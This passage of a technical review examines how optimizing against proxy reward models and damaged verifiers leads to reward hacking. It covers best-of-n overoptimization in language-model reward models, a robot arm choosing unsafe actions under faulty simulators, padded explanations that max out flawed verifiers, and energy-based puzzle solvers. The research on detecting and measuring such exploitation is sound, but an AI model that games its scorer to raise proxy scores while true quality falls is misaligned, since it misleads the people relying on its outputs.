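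Their labels were also unrealistically clean, because the gold model always gives the same preference for the same pair of responses. Human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time or more. Coste and colleagues therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models, including a 7B gold model, and flipped a quarter of the labels in one version. They tested n up to 12,500 (8.4 nats). When they selected responses by the average score of five proxies, quality kept rising under clean labels, but the same method led to overoptimization under noisy labels. Results with clean labels may make a scorer look more robust than it would be after training on human judgements.

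### How far the training data can take a scorer

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead ask how much true quality any method could achieve with M comparisons.

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward of standard deviation σ. Any given answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The loop sees the M comparisons and may move at most K nats from a generator that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain then obeys

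gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof establishes two separate ceilings, and the lower one applies. For the ceiling from K, a standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f over the loop's choices is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over the generator's choices. Let f be t times the chosen answer's reward above the mean, for some positive number t. Because the generator chooses blindly, this logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

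gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even perfect use of the labels cannot beat taking the best of about 2pM normal draws, with an average answer as the fallback, which gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

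If one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, the ceiling from the data is 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data does not quite double it.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a loop can come close to the ceiling. If the M comparisons cover every pair among √(2M) answers, they give a complete ranking of those answers. A loop can then take a random group of about e^K suitable answers from that set and return the top-ranked one. When K and p√(2M) are both large, its gain is asymptotically at least σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))), which is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same result holds in the limit with noisy labels, because an answer's share of wins over many comparisons shows its rank.

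They advise letting K grow in step with log(pM). Since K is roughly log n, a developer who doubles the data could about double n. The theorem does not describe loops that optimize beyond this point. The proxy in its construction is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels, so its predicted gain equals the real gain on average, leaving no exploitation gap. Quality falls only when the proxy used in practice is a worse estimate than this.

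### Testing the data ceiling

Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model from the Llama family and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B from the Qwen3 family. The training prompts were 1,000 real requests to chatbots, roughly a third of them about coding. A 4B generator wrote 600 answers to each prompt, which the researchers paired into 300 comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by using between 2 and 1,000 prompts. They evaluated each proxy on 128 other prompts with 8,192 answers each, and drew its best-of-n curve (up to 8.0 nats) with the estimator from *WebGPT*.

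They recorded the peak gold gain for each of ten values of M and fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M). For the 0.6B proxies under best-of-n, the share of variance that each form explained (R²) was:

| f(M) | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They do not distinguish √(log M) from log M at this proxy size, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones. For the 1.7B and 4B proxies, √(log M) fits best with both kinds of label, and its advantage over log M is statistically significant with exact labels. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which weights every answer in the pool by the exponential of its proxy score instead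 of always taking the top one. The abstract gives an R² of 0.97 to 0.99, but that range leaves out the noisy-label fits, which have an R² of 0.947 to 0.963.

Ten data points could hardly have distinguished log M from √(log M). Over this range of M, a straight line in log M differs from √(log M) by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. The choice matters only for extrapolation. With a thousand times more data than the largest set, √(log M) predicts a further gain 0.85 times the whole gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and log M predicts 1.1 times that gain.

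The good fit also supports the theorem less than it appears to. The fitted curve has a free starting level and a free slope, whereas the theorem has neither and depends on p, which nobody has measured. The theoretical model treats answers as unrelated, so a comparison gives information only about the two answers compared. In the experiment, the proxies had to judge new answers to new prompts, which they can do only because similar answers have similar quality. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of this generalization. They also checked the assumption that rewards are normally distributed on four prompts and found that the gold scores were skewed towards low values in all four. The experiment does establish that the peak gain grows very slowly with data, though the reason remains uncertain.

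For each proxy, the researchers chose the n with the highest average gold score on the same 128 prompts they used to report the gain, so the reported peaks are biased upward by the optimizer's curse. The bias is probably slight, because neighbouring points on the curve share most of their answers. Choosing n on half the prompts and measuring the gain on the other half, as Gui and colleagues do when they set a cap on n, would remove it.

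### Errors in the gold model

In the riddle example, the gold model gives "a pothole" 0.55 and "a sponge" 0.48. By these scores, the loop did better with 30,000 answers than with 10, though most people would say it had the right answer at 10 and lost it. The gold model is a learned scorer with errors of its own, and the experiments treat those errors as truth. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but leaves out the gap between the gold model and human intent.

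The second gap may also distort the measurement of the first. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, and their gold model and proxies share an architecture. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident nonsense, selection will raise both scores, and exploitation will look like improvement. In *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues checked best-of-n with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. It predicted human preferences well up to n = 64, but they expected its estimates to become too optimistic at larger n as the search began to overoptimize it too. Taking the gold model and the proxies from different families, as Aouad and colleagues did, should reduce the errors they share, though the proxies still learn any mistakes in the gold model's labels.

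Errors shared by the proxy and gold models hide exploitation, so a falling gold score is stronger evidence than a rising one. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy now disagrees with the model that supplied its labels, and shared errors cannot explain that. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or they may only fit biases that both models share.

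## Experiments in which the scorer's errors are known exactly

An experimenter can avoid the errors of a gold reward model by choosing a task where a program can score answers exactly, such as moving objects in a simulated world. The experimenter damages a copy of the exact scorer in one known way and gives the loop only that copy. Logging both scores for every answer the loop selects then gives the damaged scorer's error on each one, which is the difference between the two scores.

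The experiment also runs the same loop with the exact scorer as a control, because a search can give poor results for reasons unrelated to the scorer, such as a generator that never produces a good candidate. The difference between the two runs measures the harm caused by damaging the scorer.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to a simulated robot arm. The generator is π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The 60 task cases come from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot must finish a job, such as putting an apple on a plate, without gripping objects wrongly or touching obstacles or simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times in every condition.

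At each decision, the network proposes n short sequences of actions, with n between 1 and 75. The scorer simulates each sequence for five control steps in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and rates it on safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot carries out the top-rated sequence for five steps, and then the process repeats. An episode lasts up to 200 steps, so it can include up to 40 best-of-n selections.

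The researchers damaged the scorer's simulator in three ways. Output noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to each coordinate of the predicted object positions. The other two errors change the simulated physics, including motor strength, friction and object mass, so that the arm responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot always acts in the undamaged simulator. The main reference measure is safe completion, the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without violating a constraint.

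| Scorer | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Damaged, all three errors pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Output noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the search still helped. With the damaged scorers, it produced about half of the exact scorer's gain in safe completion (3.2 of 6.0 percentage points) but only a fifth of its reduction in violations (1.2 of 5.8). The ranking of the three errors is uncertain because each single-error row is based on 600 episodes, which gives a standard error of up to two points on safe completion.

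The average gap between the damaged and exact scores was a poor predictor of violations. Under output noise, the selected actions averaged 0.190 on the damaged scorer and 0.020 on the exact one. The gaps under the two physics errors were only about 0.006 and 0.005, but the scores also varied much less. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of the damaged scores at a single decision gives about 1.5 for the noise and about 0.25 for each physics error. Yet the over-responsive arm caused nearly as many violations as the noise.

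### Cases where more search did harm

Khattar and colleagues also display cases in which raising n made the robot perform worse:

| Cases | Error | n | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation | Episodes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, level 2 | Arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Obstacle avoidance, level 0 | Arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
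| Handing over a soda can | Output noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
| Placing a banana | Arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |

The researchers acknowledge that they chose these examples after seeing the results. With 60 cases, three errors and six values of n, some steep falls would appear by chance. The soda-can result compares five successes in ten episodes with one in ten, and the 90 per cent intervals for the two rates (27 to 73 per cent and 2 to 35 per cent) overlap. The human-safety result is better supported. With 18 repetitions per case instead of ten, safe completion fell from 77 to 64 per cent, but stayed above 80 per cent with the exact scorer. The obstacle-avoidance pattern weakened with the extra runs.

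Even a genuine fall need not be exploitation. In both groups with the over-responsive arm, the damaged score of the selected actions also fell between n = 30 and n = 75. Each action changes the situation the robot faces next, so runs with different n average over different situations. The level 0 obstacle cases under output noise fit the definition of exploitation better. Between n = 30 and n = 75, the damaged score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while the exact score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe completion fell from 16 episodes in 50 to 10.

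An unsafe action can score highest even when the scorer predicts the violation, if it earns enough points for progress, and an exact scorer with the same weights could rank it first too. To isolate the effect of the damage, Khattar and colleagues counted *missed* unsafe choices, where the damaged simulator predicts no violation but the undamaged one shows one.

For output noise, the researchers took the saved decisions from runs with 75 candidates and repeated the selection using only the first 5, 10, 30 or 50, discarding every candidate with a predicted violation. The number of missed unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with all 75. Reusing saved decisions keeps the situations the same for each number of candidates, except that the researchers had to exclude 268 decisions with 5 candidates because the scorer predicted a violation for all five. They excluded none with 75.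 The 268 situations were probably more dangerous, so including them only with more candidates may explain part of the rise.

The counts for the physics errors come from separate runs at each n, each with almost the same number of decisions. As n grew, missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A filter that rejects actions with predicted violations would accept all of these choices.

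The researchers tried two remedies at n = 75. One, soft selection, picks a candidate at random, favouring higher-scoring ones, instead of always taking the top one. At the best of four strengths, it raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for the weak arm, from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent for the strong arm, and from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent under output noise. Violations also fell in all three conditions. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same episodes to compare the strengths and to measure the result.

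The other remedy was to fit new weights for safety and progress, using the exact scores of saved candidates. It worked well in the human-safety group, where the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, compared with 34 under soft selection with the original weights. Across the 57 cases not used for fitting, safe completion rose only from 52.3 to 53.9 per cent for the strong arm and fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent for the weak arm. Under output noise, the fitted safety weight was zero, and both safe completion and violations rose. The new weights also made the selection sharper, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights.

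### Auditing a verifier before any search

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measure the scorer itself before anything optimizes it, whereas a robot study needs thousands of episodes to show what a damaged scorer does. Their task is to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks requests by software agents. A request has ten features, such as the user's role and the destination of the data, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check every combination and so find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision. Such a reason is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer guarantee it if any feature were removed.

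The exact scorer compares the features that an explanation cites with these reasons. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The score is their harmonic mean,

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

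Suppose a rule blocks interns without authentication from sending credentials to a public website, and no other rule applies. Then the only minimal sufficient reason has four features. The table compares the exact score with three of the damaged scores, leaving out the penalties. The sufficiency verifier checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision, the recall-only verifier ignores precision, and the outcome-only verifier checks only the stated decision.

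| Features cited | Exact | Sufficiency | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the four | 0.67 | below 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation padded with every available feature gets the maximum score from all three damaged verifiers. The other four kinds of damage are random errors in identifying which features a text cites, categories so coarse that related features count as the same, a policy with one rule missing, and a language model replacing the program that reads the citations.

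To compare the verifiers, the researchers wrote explanations with controlled citations for 60 requests. Some explanations were faithful, and others were padded, incomplete or irrelevant. The researchers defined *selection error* as the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations whose exact scores differ, counting a tie as one half. They also measured how much each verifier overrated the explanations on average. The first audit used one fixed policy, and a later one used requests drawn from many policies.

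| Damage | Selection error, one policy | Selection error, many policies | Average overrating, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Reading errors, 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 |
| Reading errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 |
| Reading errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 |
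| Coarse payload categories | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 |
| One rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 |
| Language model reads citations | not measured | 0.090 | −0.067 |

Errors that all the texts share do not affect selection error, just as they do not affect best-of-n. A verifier can also be wrong about the policy and still rank explanations well. For example, removing the most influential rule changed 10 per cent of all decisions but gave a selection error of only 0.042.

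Selection error is less informative for a loop with many candidates, though, because it describes a choice between only two texts (n = 2). The rare trap described earlier, one output in 1,000 that outscores everything else, would have a selection error of about 0.002 and still ruin the search at n = 1,000. Counting each tie as half an error also makes a verifier that ties candidates look worse than one that ranks them wrongly. An outcome-only verifier gives the same score to every explanation with the right decision, so best-of-n picks among them at random and gains nothing. The sufficiency verifier has less than half that selection error, but it scores a padded explanation above an incomplete one with a higher exact score. With enough candidates, some will get its maximum score, and whether the winner is padded or precise will depend on which kind the generator writes more often.

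The figures also depend on the mix of texts in the audit. The sufficiency verifier's blind spot does no harm if a generator never pads, but 0.208 is too low if the generator pads constantly.

When Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model against the verifiers, the sufficiency verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against verifiers that overrate explanations did more damage per unit of selection error than training against those that underrate them, though the size of the damage did not replicate in a second implementation.

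### What a testbed needs

The exact scorer has to be exact about the outcome that matters. In the robot study it covers only the next five steps, so it is a proxy for the whole episode. Soft selection with a damaged scorer reached 53.0 per cent safe completion, compared with 49.8 per cent for strict selection with the exact scorer. The difference could be chance, or strict selection could be exploiting the short horizon. The access-policy oracle is exact about the rules, but it relies on a phrase-matching program to identify which features a text cites. The researchers checked that program against a language model, not against people.

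The size of the error should be adjustable, down to zero. Arunkumar and colleagues verified that their noisy verifier matches the exact one when the noise is zero, and that removing a rule changes nothing for requests the rule doesn't affect. Without such checks, a programming mistake in the damaged copy could look like exploitation. Khattar and colleagues tested only one strength of each error, so their results don't show how much error a search of a given length can tolerate.

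The search also has to include enough candidates to find the failures. If one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault, a pool of 75 has about a 7 per cent chance of containing one that does. The robot chooses up to 40 times per episode. Over 40 choices it considers 3,000 candidates, and the probability that at least one triggers the fault is 95 per cent if the chance is the same at every decision. A study with one selection per question would need a far larger pool to be as likely to find the fault.

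Researchers who design proteins and DNA by computer have built testbeds that meet several of these conditions. They search for sequences that a model rates highly, but actually checking those sequences takes laboratory work. *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes Ehrlich functions, artificial problems whose exact values a computer can calculate almost instantly.

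An Ehrlich function scores a sequence of symbols. It bans certain symbols from following certain others, and a sequence that breaks this rule scores minus infinity, much as a cell may be unable to produce a badly designed protein. Every other sequence is scored on several motifs, which are short patterns with set gaps between their symbols. For each motif, the function finds the best match anywhere in the sequence and calculates the fraction of the motif's symbols that match. The score is the product of these fractions. With two motifs of four symbols each, a sequence that matches three symbols of one and two of the other scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

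The highest possible score is 1, and the construction guarantees that some permitted sequence achieves it. The evaluator therefore always knows how far a result is from the best possible answer. Oracle selection can't show this because it covers only the candidates in the pool. The experimenter can also adjust the difficulty with a setting that makes the score rise only when several more symbols of a motif are in place. For motifs of eight symbols, a standard evolutionary search failed completely when the score rose only with every fourth symbol, because it rarely made enough of the right changes at once. *A survey and benchmark of high-dimensional Bayesian optimization of discrete sequences* (2024) describes how a random seed and a few settings generate each function, so an experimenter can produce as many new problems as needed.

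Ehrlich functions give the exact true value of a sequence but do not include a flawed scorer. An experimenter could make one by copying the function and leaving out a motif. A search against that copy could then find a sequence with a perfect score but a low true value.

Sinai, Slocum and colleagues (2020), in *AdaLead*, do include a damaged scorer in their testbed for sequence design:

damaged score = αᵈ × true score + (1 − αᵈ) × noise

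Here d is the distance from the nearest sequence already measured, and α is between 0 and 1. The scorer is exact when α = 1, which is the control, and returns only noise when α = 0. With α = 0.9, the true score has a weight of 59 per cent at distance 5 and 35 per cent at distance 10. In one test the researchers scored all 268 million RNA sequences of length 14 and found 353 peaks above three-quarters of the maximum. Their search reached 12.8 of these peaks on average with the exact scorer, 3.8 with trained neural networks and 0.5 with pure noise. However, the search received true measurements between rounds and could use them to correct its course, which a test-time loop with a fixed scorer cannot do.

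### Do injected errors resemble learned ones?

Sinai and colleagues report that their formula imitates the performance of trained models well. The formula assumes that errors grow with distance from the data. This is plausible, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it is not always true.

Random errors at a chosen rate also don't capture every way a verifier can fail, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) acknowledge in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of training with noisy rewards. They therefore also tested a language model that predicts whether a program would pass its tests, and ran the tests to get the correct result. The errors are then realistic and still known exactly, but the experimenter can no longer set them.

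*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) applies the same idea to search. They trained scorers on comparisons between clips of simulated robots, then measured the true reward in the simulator when a planner optimized those scores and, as a control, when it optimized the true reward itself. In a best-of-n test, the candidates were noisy copies of an action proposed by a network trained on demonstrations. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons from a simulated judge, selection did worse than a single noisy action from n = 16 onwards. On a drawer-opening task, selection with the learned scorer had a true return of 530, compared with 755 for one noisy action and 898 for selection with the exact scorer. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat a single noisy action at every n.

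The learned scorers' errors were concentrated on the plans that the search would propose. For the drawer task, a scorer trained on 500 comparisons agreed with 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return on the planner's own proposals. Scorers trained on the same comparisons also shared errors. The disagreement among five of them underestimated the spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Independent random noise would not reproduce either pattern.

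An experiment with human judgements shows how such errors can arise. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips from the drawer task and could not decide on 55. The resulting scorer was 97% accurate on unseen comparisons, but when the planner searched hard for high scores from it, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The demonstration-trained network opened it every time without search. Bakshi and Bose then trained scorers on the same pairs with the correct order filled in. The planner still opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when 55 random pairs were left out, but never when the 55 undecided pairs were left out. The planner apparently needed the order of clips that were hard to tell apart, which the human judgements didn't provide.

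Experiments with injected noise may therefore understate the harm from a learned scorer with the same average accuracy. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers for robots, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) warn that a single rare region of wrong scores can make a score unusable under search. Noise spread evenly over all candidates contains no such region. But on a window-opening task, Bakshi and Bose found that search against a learned scorer raised the true return with every amount of training data they tried, even though most of the states the robot visited lay outside that data.

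## Learned energies on puzzles with computable solutions

Puzzles, like Bakshi and Bose's simulated robots, let researchers pair a scorer whose errors come from real training with a program that checks answers exactly. The program can check the answer at any point during the descent, so researchers can track both energy and correctness and see where they stop improving together.

### One descent, step by step

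Chen and colleagues call their solvers Energy-Based Reasoners. The Sudoku version works on an internal state made up of one vector of 256 numbers for each cell of the board. A run goes as follows:

1. The solver draws every number in the state from a normal distribution, so the starting state contains no information about the puzzle. The clues enter through the energy, which depends on both the state and the puzzle.
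2. Before each step, the solver adds random noise to the state, which helps it explore. The noise shrinks as the run goes on.
3. A small network computes an energy contribution for each cell and adds up the contributions. The solver calculates the slope of this sum and moves the state downhill by 250 times the slope. It then rescales each cell's vector to a fixed length, which keeps the state from growing without limit.
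4. After every block of 21 steps, the solver checks the slope. It stops if the slope is close enough to zero, or after 64 blocks (1,344 steps).
5. A linear readout converts each cell's vector into a digit.

Unlike the solver of Du and colleagues, this one can take steps that raise the energy.

The energy scores the internal state, but only the board decoded from that state can be checked for correctness. The board can therefore be wrong because the energy is low for a bad state, the search stopped too early, or the readout decoded a good state incorrectly.

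### How training shapes the energy

When Du and colleagues compare a correct solution with its corrupted copy, the network pays the penalty

−log( e^(−E⁺) / (e^(−E⁺) + e^(−E⁻)) )

where E⁺ is the energy of the solution and E⁻ that of the copy. The penalty is 0.69 when the two energies are equal and 0.05 when the solution's energy is lower by 3.

The penalty directly raises the energy only at the wrong answers that training includes, and random corruption may never produce the nearly valid boards that a search finds. For their matrix problems, such as inverting a 20-by-20 matrix, Du and colleagues therefore run two steps of descent from each corrupted answer and use the result as the wrong example. This moves the wrong examples closer to the answers that the search reaches.

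Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, measured the effect of these comparisons on the eight-queens puzzle, which asks for eight queens on a chessboard with none attacking another. Their model produced 6 valid boards in 100 attempts when trained only to remove noise from correct solutions, none when trained only on comparisons, and 97 when trained on both.

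Chen and colleagues train through the descent. They run the solver on a training puzzle, decode the last seven states of each block, and adjust the weights so that the same descent would end with fewer wrong digits. A second penalty, the convergence loss, depends on how much the state is still moving at the end of a block. It is lower when a state with a correct board settles or a state with a wrong board keeps moving. Neither penalty compares the energies of correct and wrong boards, so training doesn't guarantee that a correct board will have the lower energy.

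The descent also varies during training. Each block after the first has between 15 and 21 steps, and the multiplier on the slope is between 200 and 250. With a fixed schedule, the network could learn an energy that leads to the solution only if the solver takes the same steps as in training.

### Falling energy without better answers

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) describes a loop that steadily lowers its energy but gives far worse answers than the single pass. The task is to set each of five variables to true or false to satisfy a formula of 3 to 10 clauses. Each clause lists three variables with a target value for each, and is satisfied when at least one variable has its target value.

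An encoder turns the formula into a vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder turns that vector into five truth values. The values from this single pass satisfy about 95 per cent of clauses. The loop takes a sequence of eight vectors, sets the first to the encoder's output and fills the other seven with small random numbers. It then lowers the energy of the whole sequence by gradient descent. The decoder turns the resulting eighth vector into truth values, which satisfy about 56 per cent of clauses.

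Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was trained only on encoder outputs, not on the states the loop reaches. In support, he reports that the loop's vector moves steadily further from the encoder's output during descent. He also finds a problem with the energy itself, which was trained to distinguish model sequences from noisy copies without any information about the decoded answer. At every step, it correlates only weakly with the share of satisfied clauses.

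If only the decoder is at fault, the loop may have found good states that the decoder fails to convert into correct assignments. If the energy is at fault, the loop has exploited a score that doesn't track the answer. To distinguish these cases, a researcher could freeze the energy and train a new decoder on the final states of descent. If the new decoder recovers correct assignments, those states still contained the answer.

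Johansson proposes a similar repair, training the decoder on both encoder and loop outputs. He also proposes penalizing the loop for moving away from the encoder's output. He designed six sets of ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time) to test these and other parts of the system, but leaves the results for a later version. A new decoder might not be enough, because in one of his plots eight formulas start at different points and end in the same small cluster. If their states coincide, no decoder can identify the formula from the state. However, the plot shows only two dimensions, and the states may still differ in the others.

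The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the descent. In one passage, satisfaction is highest at the first step and then degrades. In another, it stays constant over 200 steps as the energy falls. The first passage may describe change along the sequence of eight vectors rather than over the descent steps, because its starting point is the vector that equals the encoder's output, which is the first of the eight. In that case, both accounts can be correct.

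In that case, the descent did no damage. The eighth vector began as random numbers, so it would have decoded badly before the first step, and 200 steps of falling energy did not improve it. Decoding the vector before any descent would show whether this explanation is right.

The size of the drop is also puzzling. The paper defines its measure as the clause satisfaction rate, and a random assignment satisfies on average seven out of eight three-variable clauses, or 87.5 per cent. A decoder that produced nonsense should therefore score near 87.5, not 56. A score of 56 would be plausible for a decoder with little information if the figures instead counted formulas with every clause satisfied, since random guessing would then score about 45 per cent.

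The evidence comes from a problem with five variables and only 32 possible assignments, which a program can check almost instantly. Johansson acknowledges that the key experiments need repeating with several random seeds. On his other tasks, the energy curve was a poor guide to accuracy. On a shortest-path task the energy fell just as steadily, although every method, including the single pass, scored between 0 and 3 per cent. On arithmetic the energy stayed flat, and its final value correlated only weakly (0.073) with the size of the error.

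An evaluator could have found the weakness before running the loop. When energy and quality are almost unrelated, the curve that maps energy to quality is nearly flat, so it predicts almost no improvement however far the energy falls.

### Energy-Based Reasoners on Sudoku-Extreme

Chen and colleagues tested their solver on Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of difficult puzzles that each have one solution. They trained it on 1,000 puzzles, with 1,000 rearranged versions of each, and tested it on 422,786 others. A board counts as correct only if all 81 digits are right. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by one run and by the lowest-energy result of five runs.

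| Blocks of 21 steps | One run | Lowest energy of five |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.0 | 99.2 |
| 16 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| 32 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| 64 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

Training runs lasted at most four blocks, yet the solver kept improving at sixteen times that depth, with no sign of decline on the exact measure. Earlier energies often failed under long runs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) describes an image energy that produces fairly realistic pictures after short runs but very unrealistic ones after long runs, until a second phase of training makes the long runs converge.

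Most puzzles need only a few blocks. If the solver stops once the slope falls below a small threshold, it uses 5.6 blocks on average and is as accurate as it is with 64, with less than a tenth of the computation. A much looser threshold cut the accuracy of a single run to 74 per cent.

The energy also helps identify runs that have settled at the spurious minima Chen and colleagues warn about. Choosing the lowest-energy run was more accurate than choosing the most fully converged run, and nearly as accurate as oracle selection.

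The researchers also plotted the average energy throughout the descent, separately for runs that ended with correct and incorrect boards. The correct runs reached lower energies, so energy separates the two groups. But because the plot groups runs by their final result, it doesn't show whether each fall in energy within a run makes the board better, which counting the missing digits after every step would show.

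The selection test uses at most eight runs per puzzle, too few to reveal the kind of rare trap described earlier. With eight runs, 0.08 per cent of puzzles remained unsolved. If every run on every puzzle were equally likely to produce a wrong board whose energy no correct board could beat, that would happen in at most about 1 run in 10,000. At that rate, almost 10 per cent of searches with 1,000 runs would still fail.

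### What the solver depends on

The ablations on Sudoku-Extreme used one training seed each:

| Version | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.96 | 99.79 |
| Fixed step size | 97.59 | 99.39 |
| Learned stopping signal instead of the convergence loss | 92.42 | 95.56 |
| Learned update instead of energy descent | 60.05 | 76.59 |
| No convergence loss | 45.32 | 63.12 |
| Two parallel runs per training puzzle | 99.36 | 99.90 |

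In the last version, the solver runs twice on each training puzzle and learns only from the run that comes closer to the solution. The main results come from this version.

Removing the convergence loss does the most harm. Chen and colleagues say this loss prevents overfitting. The loss also discourages the solver from settling on wrong boards that its own descent reaches but random corruption might never produce.

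The 60 per cent result for a learned update makes energy descent look more necessary than it is. Chen and colleagues note that this version keeps the rest of their training set-up, and an existing recursive model built to work without an energy reaches 87.4 per cent.

Their solver also avoids the mismatch Johansson suspects, because its readout trains on states the descent reaches. This may explain much of the difference between the two results, although the systems also differ in architecture, task and amount of training data.

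### An energy that rewarded detours

The same design went wrong on Maze-Hard, where the solver must find a specific shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. Chen and colleagues found that their usual energy formula had learned negative contributions for cells on the path. A longer path has more of these cells, so a detour could have lower energy than the shortest path. For example, if each path cell contributed −1, a detour with ten extra cells would have an energy 10 lower than the shortest path's.

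The researchers fixed this by changing the formula so that no cell could contribute a negative amount. The new energy gave path cells higher contributions than open ones, which penalizes detours. Testing only on Sudoku would not have revealed the fault, because every Sudoku solution fills the same 81 cells, so the original formula can't favour a board for having more of them.

The benchmark's scoring also needed correction because it accepts only one labelled path per maze, even when others are equally short. With one run, the solver matches the labelled path on 87.4 per cent of mazes and finds a shortest path on 94.1 per cent. Choosing the lowest-energy run of five raises the first figure by 0.9 points and the second by 0.7, much less than the 6.7-point difference between them.

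### A wrong energy or an incomplete search

Du and colleagues built a predecessor of these systems, and its results show why the cause of a failure needs to be identified. It solved 99.4 per cent of boards similar to its training puzzles, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, and 62.1 per cent of harder boards, which had 17 to 34. More descent steps made a substantial difference on the harder boards and little on the easier ones.

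On a puzzle with a known solution, an evaluator can compare the energy of the loop's wrong board with that of the true solution. The failure comes from the scorer if the wrong board has the lower energy, and from the search if the true solution does. Du and colleagues found some failures caused by the scorer, but they don't report how the remaining 38 per cent of harder boards divide between the two causes. The test is harder to apply to Energy-Based Reasoners, because many internal states can decode to the same board, each with its own energy.

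The ablations give indirect evidence. On the harder boards, accuracy was 35.0 per cent with a standard noise-removal procedure, 45.1 per cent with gradient descent, and 59.7 per cent with several descent steps on each landscape. Adding the comparisons with corrupted answers raised it to 62.1 per cent. Most of the gain therefore came from better search, although the comparisons may have been too easy and so failed to correct the energy where it mattered.

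Oarga and Du build an energy for a large problem by adding up energies for its parts. For eight queens, they train a model on the rows of one solved board and apply it to every row, column and diagonal. In the ideal case, each energy is zero when its requirement holds and large otherwise, so the sum is zero only when every requirement holds. Dai and Du caution that the method depends on the accuracy and relative scale of the learned energies. Oarga and Du warn that the sum can have minima where an invalid solution has too low an energy.

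Their experiments show both kinds of failure. On a four-queens puzzle, five standard samplers found between 5 and 12 valid boards in 100 attempts. A search with eight parallel candidates, which repeatedly drops high-energy candidates and copies low-energy ones, found 99, so the low counts came from the samplers rather than the energy. On logic formulas with 20 variables, minimizing the summed energy solved 57 out of 100. Further training on complete solutions, which corrects the sum as a whole, raised this to 91.

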